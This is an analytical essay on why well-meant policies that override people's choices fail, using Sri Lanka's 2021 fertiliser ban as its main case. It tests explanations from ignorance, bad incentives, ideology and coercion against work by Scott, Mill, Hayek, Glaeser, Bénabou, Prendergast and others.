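# Why Benevolent Overrides of People's Choices Failed: Ignorance, Bad Incentives, Ideology or Coercion Itself

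## Four explanations of failed overrides and how to tell them apart

Governments and other authorities sometimes override people's choices in favor of what officials consider better for them, as with alcohol prohibition and Tanzania's forced resettlement of farmers into planned villages in the 1970s. Some of these policies worked roughly as intended, but others left people worse off even when the planners sincerely wanted to help. Economists, historians and philosophers have long disagreed about why, and four explanations recur: that the planners knew too little; that they or their subordinates gained from doing harm or hiding it; that ideology distorted their reasoning; and that the coercion itself did harm, however good the plan.

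Sri Lanka's ban on chemical fertiliser offers some evidence for each explanation. In April 2021 President Gotabaya Rajapaksa announced that the whole country would switch to organic farming immediately, and his government banned imports of chemical fertiliser. He cited health and the environment and consulted no agricultural experts, according to Mongabay's *How Sri Lanka's forced organic transition crippled its tea industry* (2022). Many Sri Lankans already thought food grown with agrochemicals was unsafe. A prominent doctor had blamed fertiliser for a kidney disease in the rice districts, a link that research has not confirmed, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Overnight conversion to 'exclusively organic agriculture' in Sri Lanka*. *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2023) used customs records and satellite images to show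 that fertiliser imports fell by 99% at the ban's peak and rice yields fell by 32% on an unchanged cultivated area. In November 2021 the government let private firms import chemical fertiliser again. The following April, amid economic collapse and street protests, Rajapaksa admitted that the policy had been a mistake.

An override replaces what people would choose for themselves with a planner's choice, and is backed by force, a penalty or the removal of the alternative. Sri Lanka removed the alternative. Urea stopped arriving, so no police were needed in the rice fields to enforce the policy. A planner is whoever designs and imposes the override, whether an official, an expert body, a government or an AI system. Neither advice nor a subsidy that a farmer can turn down is an override.

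Failure is harder to define, because an override can fail by the planner's own goals or by the judgement of the people it overrode. Both standards compare the result with what would have happened if people had kept choosing for themselves. The fertiliser ban did badly on both. Ghose and colleagues think a shortage of foreign currency was its most pressing motive, but in their economic model the ban saved $11.5 million in fertiliser imports and cost $137.7 million in agricultural exports. The health goal also suffered, because the companion ban on pesticides brought more toxic substitutes onto the black market. Farmers protested for months, and many of their organisations refused to start the main planting season.

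The two verdicts can also differ. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, the economist Brad DeLong (1999) quotes a judgement that Soviet collective farms may have failed badly at production but served the state well as a means of taking grain and controlling the countryside. If taking grain was the goal, the planners succeeded at the peasants' expense, and there is no planning failure to explain. A benevolent override should therefore be judged by the goals the planner sincerely held, which are hard to identify when motives are mixed, as Rajapaksa's were.

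### Changing one cause at a time

The counterfactual test asks whether a failure would still have occurred had one cause been absent and the others present.

The knowledge explanation is that the override failed because the planner lacked facts about people, places or consequences. The test is whether supplying those facts would have changed the decision. Sri Lanka's government did lack evidence. The only long-term trial comparing organic with conventional methods was on tea, and it had shown no clear advantage for organic growing. But the government could have known that yields would crash. The country's largest agriculture faculty, at the University of Peradeniya, advised it to move in phases and in selected areas. Local economists calculated that rice losses could reach 33%, according to a US Department of Agriculture report quoted by S&P Global (2022), and satellites later recorded almost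 exactly that drop. Since these warnings did not stop the ban, more of them probably would not have either. A less obvious fact might have mattered. *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution*, a later study, concluded that even a stepwise national transition would have cost more foreign currency than buying chemical fertiliser. A slower transition would have spared farmers a shock but still missed the goal of saving foreign currency.

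The incentive diagnosis blames gains that planners, subordinates or outside interests drew from harmful decisions or false reports. The test is to imagine their motives aligned with the welfare of the people affected. Most Sri Lankan agricultural officials kept quiet, partly because they feared losing their posts and perks. Without that fear, the President would have heard more of what the Peradeniya faculty had already told him. A whole ministry might have been harder to dismiss than a faculty, but that is not obvious. Firms with links to ministers also reportedly received large sums to make organic fertiliser and did not deliver it. They look more like people who profited from the scramble after the ban than like the cause of the ban.

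Under the ideology diagnosis, the planner had the evidence, or could have had it, but his commitments led him to dismiss or misread it. The test is to correct his reasoning while leaving his facts and motives unchanged. This diagnosis fits Rajapaksa best. His government called its critics paid agents of a "fertiliser mafia", and as late as March 2022 he blamed the crop failures on poor implementation. A planner who weighed the same warnings on their merits would at least have kept to the ten-year timetable in the 2019 election manifesto. The currency shortage makes the diagnosis a little less clear, because a government desperate for dollars has a motive to believe a doctrine that seems to offer a way to save dollars.

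Ignorance, bad incentives and ideology can all leave a planner acting on false beliefs. With ignorance, nobody had the missing fact. With bad incentives, somebody had it but withheld it, and with ideology, the planner heard it but didn't believe it. Showing that the planner didn't know the truth is therefore not enough to identify the cause, and giving him better information would fix only one of the three problems.

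Unlike the other three diagnoses, the coercion diagnosis doesn't depend on the plan being bad. It holds that the override failed, or did more harm than good, because people were compelled. Making the same plan voluntary is a weak test of this, because almost any bad plan does less harm when people may refuse it. If the farmers had been given free compost and the same campaign, but urea had stayed on sale, most of them would presumably have kept buying urea, and the harvest would have held. That would show only that compulsion spread someone's mistake. A test of whether compulsion does damage of its own needs a sound plan, and has to compare how the same people fare when the plan is optional and when it is compulsory.

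Sri Lanka offers only weak evidence on that point. After the ban, just 1% of farmers in a survey wanted to farm completely organically, which Land and Climate Review's *Why was organic policy blamed for Sri Lanka's financial crisis?* describes as part of a collapse in support. Coercion may have put farmers off a practice that some would have adopted voluntarily, but they had also just watched their crops turn yellow, which is enough to explain why they disliked the method. Before 2021, some voluntary organic growers claimed to run viable farms on plots of under a hectare, but they had picked the crop and the place to suit the method, so their experience doesn't show whether coercion made the difference.

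| Diagnosis | Change one thing | What should turn up if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Supply the missing facts | The results surprise the planner, who corrects course once they arrive; disinterested planners make the same error |
| Incentive | Align motives with the welfare of those affected | Somebody gains from the harmful course; subordinates say one thing in private and report another |
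| Ideology | Correct the reasoning, with facts and motives unchanged | Warnings reach the planner, who rejects them and blames failure on enemies or poor execution, even at cost to himself |
| Coercion | Make the same plan voluntary | Even a sound plan does worse when compelled; evasion and resentment outlast it |

The four explanations can leave overlapping evidence. An official who fears punishment and one who believes in the policy may file the same false report. We could distinguish them only by reading their private letters or seeing whether their reports changed when the penalties did.

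### Causes that work together

James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the most influential account of planning disasters, does not attribute them to just one of these explanations. It examines schemes such as Soviet collectivisation and argues that the worst of them needed four conditions at once. The first is the administrative ordering of nature and society through land registers, permanent surnames and standard measures, which let officials record and monitor people from a distance and so make large-scale social engineering possible. The second is "high modernism", Scott's term for excessive confidence in technical progress and in the rational design of social life, which creates the desire for such projects. The third is an authoritarian state willing and able to use its full coercive power to carry them out, and the fourth is a civil society too weak to resist.

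Scott calls all four "necessary for a full-fledged disaster", and he defends this much as the counterfactual test would require, by considering what happens when some are missing. The registers by themselves also serve public health and poor relief, and high-modernist planners who had to negotiate with organised citizens in parliamentary countries could even spur reform. The argument is plausible but thinly supported, because a book mostly about disasters cannot show that three of the conditions would not have been enough. The most useful comparison would have been a high-modernist scheme in a democracy. Scott wrote a chapter on one, the Tennessee Valley Authority in the United States, but cut it for length. Sri Lanka is at least consistent with his claim. It had an all-powerful president, but its farmers could take to the streets, and the full ban lasted about half a year.

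Scott's four conditions do not match the four diagnoses one to one. High modernism is a faith, but Scott adds that huge dams and grid cities also suited the political interests of the officials who favoured them. A weak civil society removes information as well as resistance, because democracy gives a government another way of learning what is happening. Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world* credits this point to Scott. Scott does not always count four conditions, either. Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes another passage in which he counts three elements.

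Readers have still tended to emphasise a single cause in the book. DeLong reads it as mainly an argument about knowledge, a restatement of Friedrich Hayek's case that no central authority can gather what scattered individuals know. The political theorist Jacob Levy, in *Letters to the Editor* (2010), puts more weight on how planners respond to their ignorance, by reshaping society until it becomes knowable. He sees a forerunner in Adam Smith's "man of system", who moves people like chess pieces and forgets that each has its own principle of motion. Scott separates the question of how a scheme gets imposed on a whole society, which his four conditions explain, from the question of why it then fails, which he explains by knowledge. Formal plans depend on informal practices that nobody wrote down, which is why workers can nearly halt a factory by following its rules to the letter.

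If causes work jointly, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the damage each one did. Let *E* be 1 if the plan contains a serious error and 0 if it does not, and let *C* be 1 if the planner compels people to follow it and 0 if they may refuse. The loss is then

*L* = *aE* + *cC* + *jEC*,

where *a* is the loss from the error when people may refuse, *c* is the loss from compelling a sound plan, and *j* is the extra loss when error and compulsion meet. Suppose that *a* and *c* are zero and *j* is 30. Correct the error and the whole 30 disappears. Drop the compulsion and the whole 30 disappears as well. Each cause is responsible for all of it, so the "shares" add up to 200%, and an even split would be a bookkeeping convention. Shares have a clear meaning only when *j* is zero. With *a* at 10, *c* at 5 and *j* at 15, the total is again 30, but half of it belongs to neither cause alone.

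In its strict form, the coercion diagnosis is the claim that *c* is greater than zero. Evidence that a foolish plan did no harm until somebody enforced it bears on *j*, not *c*, so critics of planning are wrong to cite it as proof that coercion is harmful in itself.

The test can also mislead in the other direction, by missing real causes. Suppose that officials hide the bad news and that their leader would not have believed it anyway. Fixing only one of these faults would not prevent the disaster, so a test that changes one thing at a time would wrongly rule out both as causes. When either cause is sufficient on its own, we have to remove both at once to see their effect.

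### Mill, and the two kinds of harm in coercion

The philosopher John Stuart Mill held more or less all of these diagnoses at once in *On Liberty* (1859). His principle was that society may restrain adults to protect others but not for their own good. This would not fully rule out a fertiliser ban, since farm chemicals reach other people's food. He thought the strongest argument against public interference with purely personal conduct was that, when the public does interfere, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". Mill argued that even the most ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, while outsiders must rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong for him.

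That is the knowledge diagnosis, but Mill also argues that other people's interest in a person's welfare is trifling compared with his own. He adds that no reform can succeed against the interest of an entrenched bureaucracy, and that the power to compel others corrupts even a gifted man who holds it. He also says the public mistakes its own distastes for moral law, which is close to the ideology diagnosis.

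Mill makes two sorts of claim about coercion. The first concerns effects that an observer could in principle measure. He thought that people of independent character rebel and make a show of doing the opposite of what they are told. His example is the licence of Charles II's reign after the Puritans. By the time he wrote, several American states had repealed their alcohol bans because they could not enforce them. He also thought that judgement, like a muscle, weakens without use, so people whose rulers decide everything for them become worse at deciding. All these effects belong in *c*, although the last might take a generation to appear.

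The other claim is that coercion is a loss in itself, whatever happens to health, income or character. Mill complains that common opinion hardly recognises individual spontaneity as having "any intrinsic worth", and he writes that a person's own way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode". That famous line is ambiguous, because the next sentences are about coats and boots that have to fit the wearer, which is the knowledge argument again. He comes closer to the claim when he grants that a man might be guided along a good path and kept from harm without using his own judgement, and asks what his comparative worth as a human being would then be. Even there, the loss he has in mind could be the stunting of the man's faculties, which is an effect. Apart from all such effects, there is still the value of self-direction, of running one's own life by one's own decisions.

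Trials and natural experiments can show whether compulsion lowers harvests or trust, but not whether self-direction has value for its own sake. A counterfactual test cannot settle the second question, because removing the compulsion removes the loss by definition. Evidence can show whether people treat losing control of a decision as a loss, for example by accepting a worse result in order to keep the decision. If they do, an override can meet all its planner's goals and still fail in the judgement of the people it overrode. That would not make every such override wrong, because a large enough gain can justify a real loss. Mill held that the errors people make against advice are "far outweighed" by the evil of letting others constrain them for their own good, but he gave no method for comparing the two.

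## What theory says about planners who know too little, serve themselves or deceive themselves

Mill claimed that outsiders know and care less about a person's life than he does, but he didn't work out when this would lead them to make worse choices for him than he would make himself. Economists have since tried to work this out. Most of them leave compulsion aside and study only what the planner can find out, what he stands to gain, and how he responds to bad news.

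### Facts that stay with other people

The best-known argument about what a planner can find out comes from Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He was writing about centrally planned economies, so his premises are mostly about business. Using resources well depends on facts about particular places and moments, such as which machine stands idle or which steamer is about to sail half empty. These facts are scattered among many people in incomplete and often contradictory bits, and they change from day to day, so a complete survey would be out of date before anyone finished it. Statistics don't solve the problem, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that a central board cannot collect all this knowledge and then issue orders, so it has to leave the decisions to the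 "man on the spot".

Hayek thought prices made up for how little the man on the spot knows about the rest of the economy. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive and thousands of manufacturers use less of it. They don't need to know why the price rose, and they would do the same if somebody had found a new use for tin.

Hayek conceded that a panel of well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge. Many benevolent overrides rest on a scientific claim, such as that smoking causes cancer, and the planner may well know more about it than the people he overrides. Hayek's argument applies to the next question, whether a particular smoker, with his own pleasures and prospects, would do better to quit.

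Three claims are often attributed to Hayek: that the relevant facts are dispersed, that some of them are tacit (people use them in acting but cannot fully put them into words or data), and that some don't exist until people choose. Only the first is plainly in the essay. Hayek hints at the second when he writes that some knowledge by its nature "cannot enter into statistics", but, as *Markets and Metis* (2024) points out, his examples are local facts that would be fairly easy to articulate. A clerk could report a half-empty hold by telephone, but would find it much harder to report how to farm a particular valley, the sort of know-how Scott had in mind. The third claim is barely in the essay. The economist James Buchanan stated it outright in a short 1982 note, *Order Defined in the Process of Its Emergence*. In his view, people don't have a finished ranking of everything they might do. They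 work out what they want as they choose, so even an all-knowing designer could not predict the result.

The three claims have different weaknesses. Dispersed facts stop being a problem if people are willing to report them and can do so easily and quickly enough. A planner can partly get around tacit knowledge by watching what skilled people do instead of asking them to explain it. Better communications can't give a planner facts that come into being only through choice, but this claim applies to the fewest cases, because people know some of their preferences, such as not wanting cholera, without making a series of choices to discover them.

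Socialist economists had an answer to Hayek. Oskar Lange proposed in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices, raising them where goods ran short and lowering them where stocks piled up. W. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell later argued, in *Information and Economics: A Critique of Hayek*, that modern computers and telecommunications could handle the information. The reply is that both proposals deal with facts somebody has already noticed and is willing to pass on. A manager who could cut costs by trying something new needs a reason to try it, and until he tries it there is no figure to transmit. DeLong, who calls himself a liberal Keynesian and a social democrat, writes that economists of his persuasion conceded this debate long ago. But their concession was about the central planning of production, and it would be a stretch to extend it to seat-belt laws.

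Another objection is that markets also lose information. A shopper can ask a neighbour how she keeps her hens, but he can't learn from the price of supermarket eggs how those hens were kept. *Markets and Metis* uses this example to question Hayek's claim that prices pass on the "most essential" information, since people can disagree about what is essential. This seems right, but it doesn't help the planner much, because even though individuals choose with poor information, he still needs better information than theirs.

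### What a paternalist would have to know

Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, applied Hayek's argument to policies meant to protect people from their own mistakes. They argued against behavioural economists, who had found that people often fail by their own standards, for instance by saving less than they mean to. Some of the resulting proposals, such as enrolling workers in a pension plan they can leave, are not overrides, while a tax on fatty food is a mild one. Rizzo and Whitman grant that people make such mistakes and ask only whether a planner could know enough to help, leaving aside his motives and biases.

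They think a planner would need to know six things: what a person truly prefers, how large each of that person's errors is, how far the person already corrects them, how the errors interact, whether the person will stop correcting them once the state steps in, and how much all of this varies between people.

True preferences are already hard to identify. Suppose that a man, asked today, would rather have $100 in two years than $85 in one. When the year is up, he changes his mind and takes the $85. His choices are inconsistent, and economists usually describe the second as too impatient. He values a dollar delayed by a year at 90 cents when both dates are in the future, but at only 80 cents when he could have the money now. A policy could make him consistent by holding him to either rate, and his behaviour doesn't show which is right. Rizzo and Whitman cite research in which people looking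 back over long periods regretted missed pleasures more than indulgence, so the more patient rate isn't necessarily the better one.

People who know someone well also choose worse for him than he does for himself. Rizzo and Whitman cite the economist Joel Waldfogel, who found that consumers got 10% to 18% more value per dollar from things they bought themselves than from gifts, most of which came from friends and family. Officials know people less well than their friends and family do, so they would presumably choose no better. This comparison is only suggestive, because gifts such as sweaters are easy purchases and paternalists worry about difficult ones, such as pensions.

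The size of the error matters just as much. In a model by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, half the population has perfect self-control and the other half discounts everything in the future by an extra amount. The best tax on an unhealthy good is 5.15% if that extra discount is 1%, and 63.71% if it is 10%. Estimates of people's impatience differ by more than that between studies, so a well-meaning government could easily set a tax twelve times too high.

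Planners may also overlook what people already do about their own weaknesses. Rizzo and Whitman describe a worker who tends to drink away his pay, so he takes a route home that avoids the bar or asks his employer to pay the money straight into the bank. Someone who measured his weakness in a laboratory, where he can't take these precautions, would overestimate how much help he needs. And if the government solves the problem for him, he may drop his own precautions, including those that protected him from other temptations.

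Rizzo and Whitman perhaps set too strict a standard. A planner can do some good with any policy that beats doing nothing, even if it isn't the best one. In the tax example, a government that couldn't tell the two cases apart could charge 5%, which would be about right in one and presumably a small improvement in the other. Rizzo and Whitman could answer that even this small tax makes people worse off if the far-sighted preference isn't the true one.

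The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the most direct objection in *Hayekian Behavioral Economics*. He argues that planners can learn what people want by looking at what they choose when they are well informed, paying attention and free of obvious bias. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Unsolved Hayekian Knowledge Problem in Behavioral Economics*, reply that generalisations will not advance the debate and that it has to turn to the details of particular policies. Their earlier list suggests a likely problem with Sunstein's method, which is that the informed choosers may have different tastes and budgets from the people the policy is for. The method should therefore work best where informed people nearly all choose the same thing. For example, almost nobody who knows that a well contains arsenic keeps drinking from it, so a planner who closes the well needs to know hardly anything else about the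 people who use it.

### Officials with less at stake

Even if anyone could find the facts with some effort, a planner may not make that effort, or may benefit from ignoring what he finds.

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the standard account of capture, in which an interest group steers a public programme for its own profit. Stigler assumed that an industry gains a great deal if it can turn the state's power to compel against its competitors, and that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little at stake. Suppose a rule costs each of ten million people one dollar and gives the proceeds to five firms. No citizen will give up an afternoon to save a dollar, but each firm could spend nearly two million dollars on lobbying and still profit. Stigler concluded that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run mainly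 for their benefit. He tested this partly on American truck weight limits in the 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

In William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), a bureau provides too much service even without pressure from an outside interest. Its head wants a bigger budget, perhaps because he sincerely believes in the bureau's work. The legislature knows what it would pay for a given amount of service, but only the bureau knows what the service costs. Suppose the first health inspection is worth about 100, each further one is worth 1 less, and every inspection costs 60. The right number is 40, because each one after that is worth less than it costs. But the bureau can offer 80 inspections for 4,800 or none at all, and the legislature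 can just about accept, because 80 inspections are worth 4,800 in total. The eightieth is worth only about 20, and the losses on the last forty cancel the net gain from the first forty.

Niskanen's argument loses its force if the legislature can find out the real costs, for example by auditing the bureau or making it compete with a rival. Critics replied that legislatures do both, and Niskanen later conceded that officials care more about the slack in their budget than about its total size. Stigler's argument weakens when the losers organise too, or when opposing industries cancel out each other's influence. Both men were explaining self-interested policy in general, and much of what they describe is only nominally benevolent. However, capture does explain how a sincere override could continue after its promoters have lost interest.

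*Paternalism and Psychology* (Glaeser 2006) is more relevant because it extends to officials the behavioural economists' finding that people make mistakes. How many mistakes officials make depends on how hard they try to avoid errors and how hard others try to mislead them.

In Glaeser's first model, learning the truth takes effort, and an official, though perhaps strongly altruistic, cares less about a citizen's welfare than the citizen does. Suppose a habit does a citizen $16,000 of net harm, but he initially thinks it equally likely to be harmless. Each percentage point added to his chance of learning the truth is then worth $80 to him. If the first point takes a dollar's worth of effort, the second two dollars' worth and so on, he stops at 80%. An official who cares half as much stops at 40%.

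Glaeser's second model adds a firm that profits from the habit and pays to spread doubt about the harm. Misleading one official is cheaper than misleading millions of customers, so the official is wrong more often than they are. As evidence, he cites the $209 million that the American health sector spent on lobbying in 2000, compared with the $2.96 billion that the drug company Pfizer alone spent on advertising in a single year. He admits that such totals don't measure what it costs to change a mind. Divided government helps because the firm must then persuade several officials.

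His third model is about voters who choose the planner. Even a voter who believes he has an unrealistically high 5% chance of deciding the election has only one-twentieth as much reason to study the question as someone choosing for himself. In a 1998 poll that Glaeser cites, 63% of Americans thought their government spent more on foreign aid than on Medicare, the health programme for the elderly.

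His premise that higher stakes produce better judgement has limits. He cites an experiment in which people made a simple judgement while others in the room gave wrong answers. Higher stakes cut conformity by half when the task was easy but, according to a footnote, increased it when the task was hard. Hard questions are also the ones people most often want a planner's help with.

A bigger weakness in Glaeser's argument, which he mentions only briefly, is that an official can learn something once on behalf of everyone. If an official decides for a million people in the same position, he can care about each of them one ten-thousandth as much as they care about themselves and still have a hundred times as much reason as any one of them to find out the truth. This assumes that his concern grows with the number of people affected, which is doubtful for an official whose main aim is to avoid blame.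 It also assumes that the truth is the same for all of them. If it differs from person to person, he has to study each case separately and loses his advantage. Glaeser's case against well-meaning officials therefore depends a good deal on Hayek's. It is much weaker for a question like whether smoking causes cancer than for one like whether a particular man should change his job.

Economists such as Peter Boettke, Peter Leeson and Mark Pennington combine these worries in a method they call robust political economy. They judge an institution by how it performs when the people in it know little and also when they are selfish. David Hume gave similar advice when he recommended designing a constitution as if every man were a knave. The analyst relaxes one assumption at a time. He first assumes the planner has perfect motives and asks whether he could know enough, as Rizzo and Whitman do. He then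 assumes the planner has access to the facts and asks whether he would use them well. This resembles the counterfactual test, except that the analyst applies it to a design before anything has gone wrong.

This method can be applied to markets as well as governments, since sellers can also be ignorant or dishonest. A fair user would put a private seller of patent medicines through the same test as a ministry of health, though the obvious complaint is that the method's users are harder on governments. The method is also a kind of worst-case reasoning, and an institution that copes best with ignorant or dishonest people may not be the best one for the mixture of people who actually run things. Worst cases deserve more weight when people cannot opt out of a decision or reverse it, which is true of many overrides.

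### Denial that spreads

A planner may have the facts and stand to gain from acting on them, yet refuse to believe them. Neither dispersed knowledge nor weak incentives explains this refusal, which Bénabou (2013) models in *Groupthink*. He assumes that hope is pleasant and dread unpleasant even before anything happens. Someone who gets bad news about a project can therefore accept it and act on it, or explain it away, enjoy his hopes a little longer and probably make a worse decision.

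Which he does depends on what his colleagues do. In the model each person's payoff is

*U* = *θ*[*αe* + (1 − *α*)*E*],

where *θ* is the value of the project, *e* is his own effort (0 or 1), *E* is the average effort of the others, and *α* is the share of his fate that depends on his own effort. Say that the news is bad, so that *θ* is −10, and that *α* is 0.2. If the others would stop on hearing the news, he can accept it calmly, because once he stops too he loses nothing. If they will carry on regardless, then accepting the news means knowing that he will lose 8 whatever he does. Joining them in denial costs him only another 2, plus the wasted effort, and spares him the dread. So he has more reason to deny bad news when others deny it, and a whole organisation can settle into a delusion that no member could profitably leave alone. If the others' persistence does him good, the effect reverses.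 Their optimism then makes the truth easier to bear, and denial limits itself.

By the same logic, subordinates in Bénabou's model take their beliefs from their leader, because his mistakes hurt them far more than theirs hurt him. In Sri Lanka, an official who privately accepted the Peradeniya faculty's warning could not have stopped the fertiliser ban and would only have started worrying sooner.

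There is decent evidence of motivated thinking in individuals. Bénabou cites experiments in which people learned how they ranked on intelligence and adjusted their opinion of themselves less after bad news than after good. Many paid to avoid seeing their exact score. For organisations, he relied mainly on case studies and official inquiries, because nobody had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market.

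Bénabou's best evidence for self-deception comes from the American housing crash. Middle managers who packaged mortgages for a living were more likely than comparable outsiders to buy a house for themselves at the peak of the market, and slower to sell as prices fell. An economist can object that people who persist with a doomed project are usually paid to, or reasonably suppose that others know something they don't, which would make the cause bad incentives or ignorance rather than delusion. But these managers were risking their own money, and they were closer to the facts than almost anyone.

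According to the model, denial stops spreading when people are less affected by each other's errors. A member who can leave the project and take his resources with him has less reason to fear the truth. Protecting dissenters also helps, but the protections have to be set up early. Bénabou shows that a group may want them before it knows what the news will be, then unanimously want to silence whoever reports the news if it is bad.

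Bénabou's model doesn't include ideology in the ordinary sense. The people in it have hopes for the project but no doctrine. A doctrine could make things worse by raising expectations of the project and giving people reasons to discount each warning. But Bénabou's result suggests that a strong enough hope, widely shared, could produce much the same behaviour without one.

### How subordinates make a planner ignorant

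*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) presents a model in which these causes overlap. An employer often has no objective measure of a subordinate's work, so he judges it by whether it agrees with his own opinion. A subordinate who has some idea of that opinion then has a reason to repeat it.

A small example shows how much damage this can do. An inspector reports whether a district's harvest is good or bad, which are equally likely. If he walks the fields, he gets it right 80% of the time. His superior has his own impression, which is right 70% of the time, and pays the inspector 100 if the report matches it. At first the inspector has no idea what the superior thinks. If he sees a bad harvest, the chance that the superior also thinks it bad is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. An honest report earns him 62 on average and a false one 38, so he tells the truth. He also walks the fields,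 because guessing would earn him only 50 on average. By following the reports, the superior is right 80% of the time.

Now suppose that the inspector hears gossip about his superior's impression of the harvest, and that it is right nine times out of ten. He sees a bad harvest but hears that his superior thinks it good. He puts the chance that the gossip is right at about 85%, so an honest report would earn him 15 and reporting a good harvest would earn him 85. He would start lying once the gossip was more than 62% reliable. Soon he stops visiting the fields, because he can earn 90 by repeating the gossip without making the trip.

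| | Inspector has no idea of the superior's opinion | Inspector hears it through gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Report matches the superior's opinion | 62% | 90% |
| Report is true | 80% | 66% |
| Superior is right when report and opinion match | 90% | 70% |

The superior now hears agreement more often but has less reason to believe it. If he still thinks his inspector is honest, he will be 90% sure of things that are true 70% of the time. He is right in 66% of cases if he follows the reports, which is worse than if he had dismissed the inspector and trusted his own impression.

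Sending a second inspector on the same terms would not help, because he would hear the same gossip. The ignorance is real, but incentives produced it, as they did with harvest figures in China's Great Leap Forward. Nobody in the example is an ideologue, though a superior whose ideology was well known would make the inspector's guess much easier.

Prendergast drew two further conclusions. An employer may do better to give up performance pay altogether, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. Decisions will also tend to move towards the top, since it makes little sense to delegate to people who only repeat what they have heard. In farming, this means that even more decisions are made by someone far from the fields.

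Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that employers face this trade-off. They show that a suitably designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, gets the worker both to make an effort and to tell the truth. If they are right, yes-men are a sign of badly written contracts. But governments rarely have much freedom to fine-tune what they pay an inspector for each report. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, studied an adviser who wants the same things as the person he advises, except that he ignores the value she would get from turning down all his proposals. He still slants his recommendations towards projects that look good to her, even under the best arrangement that doesn't involve payments.

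Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, thinks the real problem lies in government, because a firm full of yes-men loses money and tends to fail, whereas a ministry can carry on. This is plausible, but the mortgage business shows that such firms can also survive for years in a market, and that the losses may be very large when they fail.

Prendergast's problem goes away if the superior can check reports against something other than his own opinion. In the example, he could have the grain weighed and pay the inspector for being right. The inspector would go back to the fields, as long as the weighers did not also depend on the superior's approval.

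## What theory says about the costs of coercion itself

Suppose somebody does weigh the grain, the inspectors go back to the fields, and the planner reaches the right decision. Forcing people to follow it may still do harm of its own, which is *c* in the formula for the loss from an override. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have between them suggested six ways compulsion could do harm, of which five are claims about effects and one is a claim about value.

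### Evasion and the loss of exit

People who dislike a rule look for ways around it, even if it is a good rule. A farmer who wants banned fertiliser has to pay a smuggler and hide the sacks, and the state has to pay an inspector to look for them. None of this money or effort goes into growing rice. Concealment also deprives the planner of information. A patient who has skipped a compulsory course of pills has a reason not to tell his doctor, so compulsion can create ignorance regardless of how widely the facts are scattered.

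These are claims about effects, and they belong in *c*. If the plan is wrong, evasion can help, because anyone who gets around the rule also escapes the planner's mistake. But it doesn't always help, as Sri Lanka's black market in more toxic pesticides showed.

Compulsion can also take away the exit right, a member's right to leave a collective or scheme and take his resources with him. If he can leave, managers and fellow members have a reason to do their share, and the planner can learn from his departure that something may be wrong. The economist Justin Yifu Lin explained China's famine by the loss of that incentive. Losing it does harm even under a sound plan, because a well-designed farm still does badly if its members shirk. Losing the warning matters mainly when the plan is wrong or becomes wrong as conditions change, so that loss belongs in *j*, the extra loss when error and compulsion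 occur together.

### Crowding out

Another claim about effects is that enforcing an action or paying for it can weaken a person's own motive for doing it, which is called crowding out. Economists have usually assumed that a fine gives people an extra reason to act without changing their sense of duty. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call this the separability assumption. They surveyed fifty experiments and concluded that the assumption often fails, and that incentives weaken public spirit more often than they strengthen it.

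Crowding out can occur without making a policy counterproductive. Suppose 40 households in 100 sort their rubbish out of duty, and a fine would give another 30 a reason to do it. Under separability, 70 would sort. If the fine leads 10 of the dutiful households to see not sorting as something they can pay for, only 60 will. The fine still increases sorting, though by less than the planner expected, and it would backfire only if more than 30 dutiful households stopped.

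In the most striking case that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe, a limit on sick leave backfired. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days. Ten times as many firemen called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day as the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the next year the firemen claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. The case is only an anecdote, and it mixes the effect of the limit with a quarrel over bonuses. The firemen may also have taken the limit as permission to use all fifteen days.

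Bowles and Polanía-Reyes give four reasons why an incentive might weaken a motive. It may reveal something about whoever imposed it, such as a belief that people are lazy. It may suggest that the situation is commercial and conscience doesn't apply. It may make people feel that they no longer act of their own accord, and it may change what they learn to care about over time. A planner whom everyone trusts might avoid giving offence, but people could still feel that the choice was no longer theirs, because that feeling doesn't depend on what they think of him. The motive should return after the rule is removed if only the situation weakened it, but it may not if people have learned different motives.

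The harm a penalty does to people's motives may depend less on its size than on its existence. If so, a small fine is a poor compromise, because it does as much of this harm as a large one and gives people little reason to comply.

Most of this work concerns payments and fines, and it doesn't fully apply to overrides that remove the alternative. A farmer who can't buy urea will do without it whether or not he feels a duty to, but he still needs some motive to make good compost, and a ban could weaken that motive. *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, by Schmelz and Bowles (2026), examines enforced restrictions, and its survey of Germans found resentment even among people who would have adopted a green lifestyle voluntarily.

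### Why people resist control

Crowding out explains why people might stop wanting to do something, and in 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm tried to explain why they might start wanting to do the opposite. He assumed that people believe they are free to do certain things, and that when someone threatens or removes one of these freedoms, they often want it back. He called this motive reactance.

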